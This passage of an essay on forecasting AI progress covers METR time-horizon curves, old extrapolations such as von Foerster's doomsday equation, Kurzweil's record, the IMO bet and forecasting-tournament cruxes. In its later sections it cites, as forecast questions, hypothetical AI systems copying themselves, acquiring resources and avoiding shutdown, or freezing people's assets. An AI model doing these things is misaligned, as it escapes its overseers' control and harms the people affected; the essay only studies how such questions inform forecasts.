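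In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander gave the paper first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" because the next model landed far above the predicted plateau. He was right about the plateau, but METR's long-run exponential failed the same test. In the table above, its predictions for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are further off than the sigmoid's. It is slightly closer only for Mythos Preview, where both predictions are too low by a factor of more than four. These measurements count against both a ceiling of a few hours and a seven-month doubling time. They favour a faster exponential or a superexponential, but don't show which.

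### What Ge and colleagues predicted

Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and wrote that they did not aim "to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". They called continued exponential growth plausible but thought a plateau might come soon. They also asked people to check, as more data came in, which models had predicted it better.

Some of their wording went further. The paper's summary states that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", and the conclusion describes progress as plateauing or possibly linear. Those are claims about the present, and the systems released over the following months counted against them. Their more modest claim, that the data up to November 2025 could not rule out a plateau, agrees with Moss and still holds.

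In their second argument, they proposed that a system's time horizon is the product of its base model's ability and the gains from training it to reason, and that each follows its own sigmoid. They estimated the base model's turning point at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and the turning point for reasoning at 6 June 2026.

They also proved a result about products of sigmoids. Each sigmoid starts out exponential, so their product does too, and the product slows down each time one of them levels off. If three technologies each double every year and their effects multiply, together they improve eightfold a year. The improvement falls to fourfold a year after the first levels off and twofold after the second, and it stops after the third. In the early years, the combined trend would look very much like an ordinary exponential.

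In the simplified version used for the proof, the growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's trend sped up after 2023. The full model can produce a speed-up, because reasoning adds nothing until developers introduce it. It stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. That exponential reaches only about five hours by then, so Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had exceeded the model's forecast before its predicted plateau.

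The model flattens because it contains only two technologies. Ge and colleagues wrote that its progress plateaus unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they left experts in the field to judge how likely that is. Kurzweil also uses successive sigmoids but assumes that a new technology always arrives in time. Fitting curves to the technologies that have already arrived can't show which assumption is right.

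### One parameter and twenty-two years

The same difficulty affects forecasts that include much more than a fitted curve. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a detailed model of when AI will automate programming. One parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", sets how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. In METR's list of the chart's limits, Kwa wrote that changing this parameter can move the forecast date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on its value.

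A simplified version shows why the effect is so large. Suppose a system has a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, the next doubling takes 4.3 months, and each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the previous doubling's time. Reaching 125 working years takes a little over 14 doublings.

| Each doubling takes | Date of a 125-year time horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | late 2028 |
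| 5% less | late 2029 |
| the same time | spring 2031 |
| 5% more | spring 2033 |
| 10% more | summer 2036 |

The first and last rows are almost eight years apart, but after three doublings, which take about a year, they differ by only two and a half months. A factor-of-two error in a single time horizon, which is ordinary for METR, equals 4.3 months of progress at this rate. A year of new measurements would therefore barely separate the two extremes and could not separate 5 per cent less from no change.

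The argument that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon shows only that the curve must bend upwards eventually. It could start bending now or after another ten doublings, and the forecast date for AGI depends on when it does.

### What could separate the curves

One way to choose is to write down what each curve predicts and wait until the predictions differ by more than the measurement error. Moss's table already allows this. If a system reaches a time horizon of one month before March 2028, that will be surprising on the linear fit and expected on the quadratic. If none has reached it by the middle of 2029, all three growing curves will be less plausible and the saturating one much more plausible.

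This test works only if the measurements stay comparable, and METR has to keep changing its tasks as systems outgrow them. When it moved to the 228-task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two estimates used mostly the same systems. That change is about as large as the differences the test is meant to detect. Testing old systems on the new tasks would help, but METR could do this for only 14 of its 33 systems, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 raise the same problem.

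Another way to choose between curves is to model what causes the growth, because explanations that fit the past equally well can make different predictions about the near future. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't once it takes up a sizable share. The post therefore predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A continued speed-up through 2027 would count against this forecast.

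By contrast, METR's study of Anthropic found the company's models improving almost twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, better models are helping to produce better models faster, and that feedback could make growth superexponential. METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, though with little confidence.

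Outsiders can see little of the evidence for this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also noted that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like a speed-up. Later data could still help distinguish the two explanations for the speed-up. One caused by a one-off rise in spending on reinforcement learning should fade by the end of 2027, while one caused by AI helping with research should grow as the models improve.

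## How earlier extrapolations and dated forecasts turned out

Some older forecasts have already reached their dates, so people can compare them with what happened. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in *Science* that sent the world's population to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Korotayev compared Kurzweil's milestones with a simplified version of it. In the original, the number of people alive at date *t* is

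N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

### The doomsday equation

Most animals compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth and their numbers follow a sigmoid. Von Foerster and his students thought people might be different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could invent more and grow faster. They let the growth rate depend on population size and fitted the relationship to historical estimates. The growth rate came out almost exactly proportional to population, so each time the population doubles, the next doubling takes half as long. Starting in 1960, the doublings would take about 33 years, then 16½, then 8 and so on, for a total of about 66 years.

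"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent. The predicted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, which was too wide to support naming an exact day. The day given was the birthday of Heinz von Foerster, one of the paper's authors.

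The three claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their error at about ten years, since they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation, measured in calendar years. On their curve, the population had doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, but would double infinitely many times between 1958 and the predicted date.

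The table compares the curve with the UN's current mid-year population estimates, in billions. The World Bank's figures, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes in FRED's *Population, Total for World*, differ from the UN's by less than half a per cent.

| Year | Curve | UN estimate | How far off the curve is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 11% too low |
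| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.32 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.15 | 14% too high |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.99 | 61% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.84 | 3.7 times too high |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.23 | 16 times too high |

World population stayed above the curve for more than thirty years. In 1987 *Science* published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which is on a list of follow-ups kept by Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, noted that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. On the UN's current figures, the curve overtook the actual population at about that time.

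The growth rate was a much earlier warning sign. The curve implies growth of about 1.9 per cent in the year to mid-1975 and a higher rate every year after that. The actual rate peaked at 2.2 per cent in 1964 and fell below the curve's in 1975. By 1987 the population was ahead of schedule only because of its earlier lead, which had been shrinking for twelve years.

IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was closer than many demographers' projections, but this depends on which projections are compared. For 1980, the formula gave 4.01 billion, and the true figure was about 4.44 billion. According to the United Nations' *World Population Totals for 1980*, the UN's projections for that year were 3.28 billion (made in 1951), 3.63 billion (1954) and 4.22 billion (1957). The formula was closer than the first two, but less close than the 1957 projection,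 which the UN made three years before the paper appeared.

### Why a good fit failed

The formula relied on a loop in which more people produced better technology, and better technology allowed more people to survive. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) argues that the loop broke when population growth slowed in the 1960s. Technology kept improving, but families did not use their new wealth to have more children. All 24 estimates predated this change, so they could not have shown it.

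*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failed forecast to the formula's lack of any limit on resources. Limited resources are a good reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but they don't explain this slowdown, since birth rates fell first in rich countries with plenty of food. Von Foerster and his students wrote that people would need to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level to stop the growth, and IBTimes UK reports that it is now slightly less than half. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer.

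Von Foerster's curve was superexponential, although UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) calls it exponential. An exponential forecast would have been far more accurate. Growth of 2 per cent a year, about the rate of the late 1950s, would have taken the population from 3.02 billion in 1960 to 9.9 billion in 2020, about a quarter above the actual figure.

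The forecast was easy to refute before November 2026 because it gave a figure for every year, and people already counted the quantity it predicted. By 2000 the curve was too high by twice its typical error, and by 2010 the gap was too large for any reasonable recount to close.

The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional, saying that the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". That statement is close to being true by arithmetic, but the assumption that growth would continue in the same way failed. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. MacEachern, who has read his papers, finds it hard to tell whether he meant a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. When *Science* sent von Foerster a reader's letter about the article,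 he wrote a withering reply, then learned that the letter was a joke and hurriedly rewrote his reply.

### Vinge's thirty years

Dated forecasts about machines are harder to score. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which they still could not do in 1985.

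In March 1993 Vinge told a NASA symposium that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". That period ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Hardly anyone thought GPT-4 was superhuman, so his forecast seems to have been wrong.

A defender could point to the words "technological means" and argue that the chips of 2023 may have been powerful enough, but people hadn't worked out how to use them. Nobody can check that until someone builds a superhuman machine and works out whether it would have run on older hardware. Vinge also gave a second, clearer version. Because AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, he named dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so that forecast is still open.

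### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil has made far more dated predictions than Vinge, and several people have marked them. The table gives the shares they judged true.

| Who graded | What they graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions from three of his books | 86% "entirely" or "essentially" correct |
| Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong, 2013 | Predictions for 2009 in a book of 1999 | About 42% true or weakly true, 44% false or weakly false |
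| Volunteers organised by Armstrong, 2020 | Predictions for 2019 in the same book | About a quarter true or weakly true, just over half plainly false |
| Dan Luu, a software engineer, 2022 | A selection of his predictions | About 7% right |

Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split Kurzweil's prose into single statements and had volunteers, many of them readers of the forum LessWrong, rate them on a five-point scale. Kurzweil counted a prediction as "essentially" correct if it came true within a year or two of its date. He put 12 of his 147 predictions in that group, which helps his score a little.

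Most of the gap between generous and strict grades of Kurzweil's predictions comes from their wording. He predicted that by 2009 people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery. A generous grader could count digital watches, while a strict one would say that Kurzweil obviously meant something new. Other predictions leave less room for interpretation, such as his prediction that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer.

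The two rounds that Armstrong organised are the most useful because they assessed predictions from the same book with the same method. The share judged true fell from 42 per cent at ten years to about 24 per cent at twenty. Neither Kurzweil's optimism about his own work nor a change in the way he wrote can explain the fall, which fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that errors grow with lead time. Most of the volunteers were different in the second round, though, so some of the fall could come from harsher marking.

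Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that AI will match human intelligence by 2029, is still open, as is his prediction of a singularity in 2045. We can learn something about Kurzweil from his record on speech recognition and wearable computers, but not much about whether these two predictions will come true.

### Forecasts that a trend would bend

Some forecasters have made the opposite mistake of expecting a trend to level off too soon. Alexander's "Hall Of Fame" in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives first place to the sigmoid fit to METR's data and third place to the UN's projections of birth rates. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the UN repeatedly predicted that they were about to level off, but they kept falling.

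South Korea is an extreme case. Its total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have at current rates, fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, while the UN's method assumed that countries with very low fertility would slowly recover. Alexander says the fall may have ended in South Korea last year, though fertility is still falling in Colombia and Chile. The UN correctly expected the decline to stop at some level, but for many years it got that level wrong.

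The UN has projected total population much more accurately. In 1957 it projected 6.28 billion people for 2000, about 2 per cent above today's estimate for that year. Part of that accuracy was luck, because the same revision's figure for 1980 was 5 per cent too low and a later error cancelled the earlier one.

| Year of UN projection | Projected for 2025 (billions) | Difference from 8.23 |
|---|---|---|
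| 1980 | 8.19 | 0.5% too low |
| 1990 | 8.50 | 3% too high |
| 1998 | 7.82 | 5% too low |
| 2002 | 7.85 | 5% too low |

The projection made 45 years ahead was ten times closer than the one made 23 years ahead. The demographers of 2002 had more data and better methods, but they had seen birth rates fall quickly in the 1990s and assumed this would continue. Total population is still easier to forecast than birth rates, because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years are alive now, and an error about Korea can cancel one about Nigeria.

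Alexander ranked the official solar-power scenarios in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* second on his list. He credits Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, with documenting them. Year after year, the agency showed new installations levelling off, but they kept growing. In 2009 it expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar power by 2030, a level the world reached in 2016.

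The agency replies that these are scenarios of what would happen under policies governments have already adopted or announced, not forecasts. This is the same kind of "if" as von Foerster's, and the reply is partly fair. But a reader who planned a power grid around the scenario would have lost as much money as if it had been a forecast. The method is also at fault, because its assumption was wrong in the same direction for more than a decade, and the agency could have noticed that governments kept adding support and panels kept getting cheaper.

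### METR's line and AI 2027

Recent AI forecasts have missed in both directions. METR's long-run trend line, which doubles every seven months, was about two doublings too low by the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR had noted in March 2025, however, that progress might have sped up.

Even the lowest of Barry's recalculations puts Opus 4.6 nearly one doubling above that line. METR made both the forecast and the measurements, but it had little to gain from showing that its own forecast was too slow. Anyone who used the seven-month rate to reassure people in 2025 was wrong, at least for tasks of this kind.

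The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. It described, month by month, how AI systems would take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo led the project, and Alexander was a co-author. One of the scenario's checkable predictions was that AI systems would score 85 per cent by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best score in August 2025 was about 75 per cent.

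In early 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and it later revised that figure upwards. In the scenario, an AI becomes better at programming than the best humans in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, 23 months become about 35, which moves the date to March 2028. The arrival of superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029.

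The authors chose which predictions to count and how to average them, so an outsider might have calculated a different percentage. Their first score was unfavourable to them, which makes it easier to trust. The later score was favourable and would be more convincing if someone else had calculated it.

In the same year, AI progress was faster than METR's long-run trend line and slower than *AI 2027* forecast, so people could truthfully report that AI was ahead of forecasts or behind them, depending on which forecast they meant.

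In 2026 the project published a sequel, *AI 2040*. The economic commentator James Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, objects that the sequel's economic argument is weak even if one accepts its technological argument. He writes that if a key premise of a scenario is absurd, we can reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd, and he bases this rule on the legal maxim that a jury may disregard all the testimony of a witness who lies about one thing.

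That is a good rule for the parts of a scenario that depend on its premise, but it is too harsh on the scenario as a whole, because a long scenario is nearly certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes ten independent predictions and each has an 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11 per cent. Grading *AI 2027* one prediction at a time, as the project does, is more informative than asking whether the whole scenario came true.

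### What forecasters expected of the benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked forecasters about the next few years as well as about extinction by AI. The institute has since scored the shorter-term questions. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI systems had reached by the summer of 2025.

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
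| MATH, competition problems in mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred. On each of the four tests, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these four likelihood ratios together would be wrong, because one surprise, how quickly language models improved, probably explains most of each ratio.

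The institute wrote the questions and graded the answers, which the forecasters could not change afterwards. That makes this a better test than Kurzweil's or the AI Futures Project's grading of their own forecasts. In 2026, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its new panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about the cost of making hydrogen with renewable power, so the results don't show that forecasters are always too cautious about technology. A high score on MATH also doesn't show how close AI is to doing a mathematician's job.

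The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. To qualify, a single system has to pass a version of the Turing test, answer puzzles about pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. In 2023 the median forecast was around 2026. By July 2026, with about 1,800 people taking part, it had moved to August 2028.

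The forecast date therefore slipped by about two years while AI systems were doing better on benchmarks than experts had expected. The wording of the question is a likely cause. Language models could do the exam and the pronoun puzzles years ago, but companies have little reason to make the same system good at a 1984 video game, and the contest that inspired the Turing test requirement has not taken place since 2019. The forecast may now mostly reflect when someone will bother to run the tests, which would make it a poor guide to how general the systems are.

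Researchers' forecasts have moved earlier, in the opposite direction from those on Metaculus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date by which researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task was 2047 in the most recent large survey, thirteen years earlier than in a survey a year before. Their date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The two dates in the recent survey are 69 years apart, though a machine that outperforms people at every task ought to be able to do their jobs. Changing a question's wording can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

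Nobody can check these dates yet, but such large revisions are informative. People whose forecasts already account for what they know should not be able to predict which way they will revise them. If researchers have moved their dates earlier in survey after survey, they were probably reacting to each advance after it happened. A shift of 48 years within one year also suggests that many of them had no firm basis for their first answer.

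### Why anecdotes can't give a base rate

The examples above can't show what share of extrapolations succeed, because they aren't a random sample. Von Foerster's paper is famous because it was absurd and had a date in its title, and newspapers wrote about it again when the date arrived. The UN's 1957 projection for 2000 got no such coverage, though it was right to within 2 per cent.

Alexander's list has the same weakness. He collected forecasts that wrongly predicted a trend would bend, and showed that this mistake is common, but he did not collect or count the forecasts that correctly predicted a bend. Someone arguing against extrapolation could start with von Foerster and the airspeed record, which would be as selective as defending it by starting with Moore's law.

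Selective memory and reporting can badly distort the apparent success rate of past forecasts. Suppose forecasters extend 200 trends, and 140 of the forecasts turn out roughly right and 60 badly wrong. Journalists remember half of the bad ones, because they are funny, and one in twenty of the good ones. People then hear about 30 failures and 7 successes and conclude that extrapolation works about 19 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 70 per cent. If the bad forecasters instead stop mentioning their predictions while the good ones write books, people overestimate how often extrapolation works.

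Scoring every forecast on a list written before the outcomes were known avoids selection bias. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel had judged fewer than half to have arrived in time, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications. This gives a base rate, though only for one pair of forecasters, and suggests that success rates differ greatly between fields. Farmer and Lafond's tests on costs come close to the same standard, except that they left out 13 technologies.

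In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like amateurs'. Many of the dates have passed, and those predictions were wrong.

This is a poor record, but until a technology arrives, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong. In 1902 everyone who had named an earlier date for powered flight had been wrong, and the Wright brothers flew the next year. The misses by themselves therefore don't show whether human-level AI is two years away or two hundred. They do lower the odds that the next forecaster with a similar argument is right, because some of the failed forecasts rested on ideas that turned out to be bad.

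## Whether early events can test a claim about a later one

If people can check a forecast only on its own date, they learn nothing from it until then. An earlier event that is more likely under one theory than under its rival would be a more useful test. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, tried to find one. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, with AI speeding up the whole economy for years before it far surpassed people. Yudkowsky expected an abrupt jump and thought the path to it hard to predict.

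### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Most of the events Yudkowsky and Christiano considered were no use as tests. Yudkowsky named several that he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano gave a 25 per cent chance to four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 per cent before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and Christiano found it "unsatisfying" to pay out only then. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could risk a surprising prediction too, but found nothing that would be settled in time.

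Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. Christiano set out the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a less than 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

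Christiano gave an AI only a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest of the six problems. He gave it an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal, because it might get one through a lucky run of easy problems. A former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition pointed out that a program built for such contests might have solved five of the six problems in 2015 while being nowhere near able to solve the last.

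Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted before the 2025 contest that no AI had yet scored a gold, though Google's specialised AlphaProof system had solved four of the six problems in 2024. Its score was one point short of gold. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. Former medallists marked OpenAI's answers, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quoted OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei added that the method was not specific to mathematics contests.

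Each system solved five problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold that year. Neither solved the sixth, so Christiano was right about the hardest problem. He had also said that a silver medal would not change his mind at all, so if each system had scored one point less, his view would have stayed the same.

People who had bet on the question disagreed about its wording. On the betting site Manifold, the question was *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky had also spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025". Christiano wanted the market to require an AI built before the contest. This mattered because a company could otherwise have trained a model on the published solutions that autumn. One trader was sure that models would solve the 2025 problems by December for that reason, but leaned towards "no" on the substance. The challenge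 on which the bet was based had also required developers to release their system beforehand, a condition that Yudkowsky had rejected and that neither company met. OpenAI announced its result within days of the exam, which largely removed the worry about timing. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed it.

### How far the result separated them

Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16 per cent and Christiano had put it at 8, so the likelihood ratio is two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. An onlooker who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky's view about 67 per cent. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and the onlooker would have given Christiano's view only about 52 per cent. Christiano measured this in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. He said Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold,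 and that he himself would gain an eighth of a bit otherwise.

An event that both sides think unlikely is usually a poor test, because if it doesn't happen, as both expect, people learn almost nothing about which side is right. If Yudkowsky's figure of 16 per cent was right, a question like this provides on average about a twentieth of a bit of evidence. It would take nearly ninety independent questions of the same kind to favour one view over the other by twenty to one. If one of them had said 80 per cent and the other 20, about four would have been enough.

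Even a ratio of two to one may be too high. Neither man had studied the subject for long, and a commenter on the bet proposed a ratio of 1.05, which would move the onlooker from 50 to about 51 per cent. Others had also thought the result more likely than either man did. One reader posted an estimate of 30 per cent, and Manifold's traders were at 58 per cent until someone bet the market down to 40. Those people earned more credit from the result than Yudkowsky did, and they needn't have held any theory about how superintelligence will arrive.

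Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to superhuman ability, from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent. Each change roughly doubles his odds. An early event can therefore bear on a claim about a later one, provided someone writes down the connection first.

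He also listed what the result would not test. Researchers had no trend in Olympiad results to extrapolate in 2022, so the result would be weak evidence about whether extrapolation works. Companies had invested little in proving theorems by machine, so a leap there would not show that leaps are likely in crowded fields such as chatbots. In his experience, events usually leave a worldview "modestly undermined" rather than refuted.

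### Choosing questions by what they would change

Yudkowsky and Christiano found their question by talking, while the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such questions by measurement. In its 2022 tournament, experts expected an AI to win the first Olympiad gold in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but the two groups often agreed about the near future while disagreeing enormously about extinction. The institute wanted to know which near events, if any, would bring their views closer together.

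For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, argued online, and met in pairs to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The participants then had to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100.

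The long-run question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the worried group 88 per cent, that AI would exceed people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by then. The groups therefore agreed that such AI would probably arrive this century, but the method would work equally well for a forecast of arrival.

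For each candidate crux, a participant gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The institute then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't, since the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the participant's overall forecast. In one of its examples, Alice gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will have copied itself and avoided shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her forecast to 28 per cent if that happened. If it didn't, she would have to lower her forecast to 15.7 per cent, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20.

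The institute then calculated how much of her uncertainty the answer should remove on average. Its figures match the standard measure in information theory, in which the uncertainty in a probability *p* is

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is greatest at a probability of 50 per cent and falls to zero at 0 and 100. Alice's uncertainty is 0.50 (using natural logarithms), and after she learns the answer to the question it will average 0.49. On average, the answer will therefore give her about 2 per cent of the information she would get from learning for certain whether the claim is true.

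This measure, the value of information, is higher when a question's answer is uncertain and when it would change the forecast a lot. The sceptics said they would become about ten times more worried if AI killed people in two escalating incidents by 2030, but they thought this so unlikely that the question's value was close to zero for them. The imaginary forecaster Carla's figures imply that learning whether an AI could finish a month-long engineering project would remove about 27 per cent of her uncertainty about superintelligence by 2035. Among the real participants, the median value of each person's best question was 5 per cent in the worried group and just under 10 per cent among the sceptics.

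In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the same measure to test a way of generating questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events that were at least 10 per cent likely and would greatly change their estimate of the probability of extinction by AI. They wrote 75 questions based on these interviews, and eight superforecasters judged them. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

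One of the best questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something such as freeze assets belonging to at least 1 per cent of a country's people for over a year. The answer was judged 3.6 per cent as informative as knowing the long-run outcome in advance, compared with 0.3 per cent for the best of the popular questions. That is a large improvement on a very low figure, but it rests on the judgements of eight people, who made many of their forecasts quickly. Still, it suggests that forecasting sites attract people to questions that are interesting in themselves, such as when a machine will pass a Turing test, and that the answers to these would seldom change a long-run forecast.

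### One question and its numbers

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured whether an answer would bring two people's views closer together, which is different from whether it would inform either of them. The best question in the study was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median pair of opponents on this question were two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael.

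| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, worried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If the answer is yes, they will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They expect to converge only because "no" is more likely and would make Yael a little less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues gave "yes" a combined probability of 22 per cent and put the expected gap once the answer is known at 21.5 points, though the rounded figures in the table give 21.7. By their calculation, the best question anyone found would remove about 5 per cent of the disagreement.

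Some worried participants said a "yes" would reassure them, since it would show testers had caught the danger in time. Others thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. An observation can't test a theory when the people who hold the theory disagree about whether the observation counts for or against it.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the worried group's was whether well-known safety researchers would become less worried. Learning the answer to the second question was expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10 per cent, because the sceptics wouldn't care what the safety researchers thought. Whether American economic growth would average 4 per cent or more until 2030 had no informational value to the median member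 of either group.

Eight weeks of argument did little to change the forecasts. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the worried group's from 25 to 20 per cent, and several people attributed their own change to news about AI policy. The disagreement doesn't seem to have come from misunderstanding, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

Arithmetic partly explains this. Somebody who gives catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising that estimate above 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of reaching 1 per cent already averages out to 0.1 per cent. Events before 2030 are also far from 2100. Both problems are smaller for a forecast of superintelligence by 2035, because many people give it a middling probability and the date is much closer. But nobody in the study wrote cruxes for that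 forecast, and Carla's 80 and 20 per cent are invented.

### AI research as the early event

Some of the questions that did reduce disagreement within pairs were about AI improving AI. The question that ranked second by one measure was whether the computing power needed for the best performance on a major test would fall a hundredfold within a month. Participants on both sides thought such a drop would be a sign that AI had learned to improve itself, the mechanism behind most forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon.

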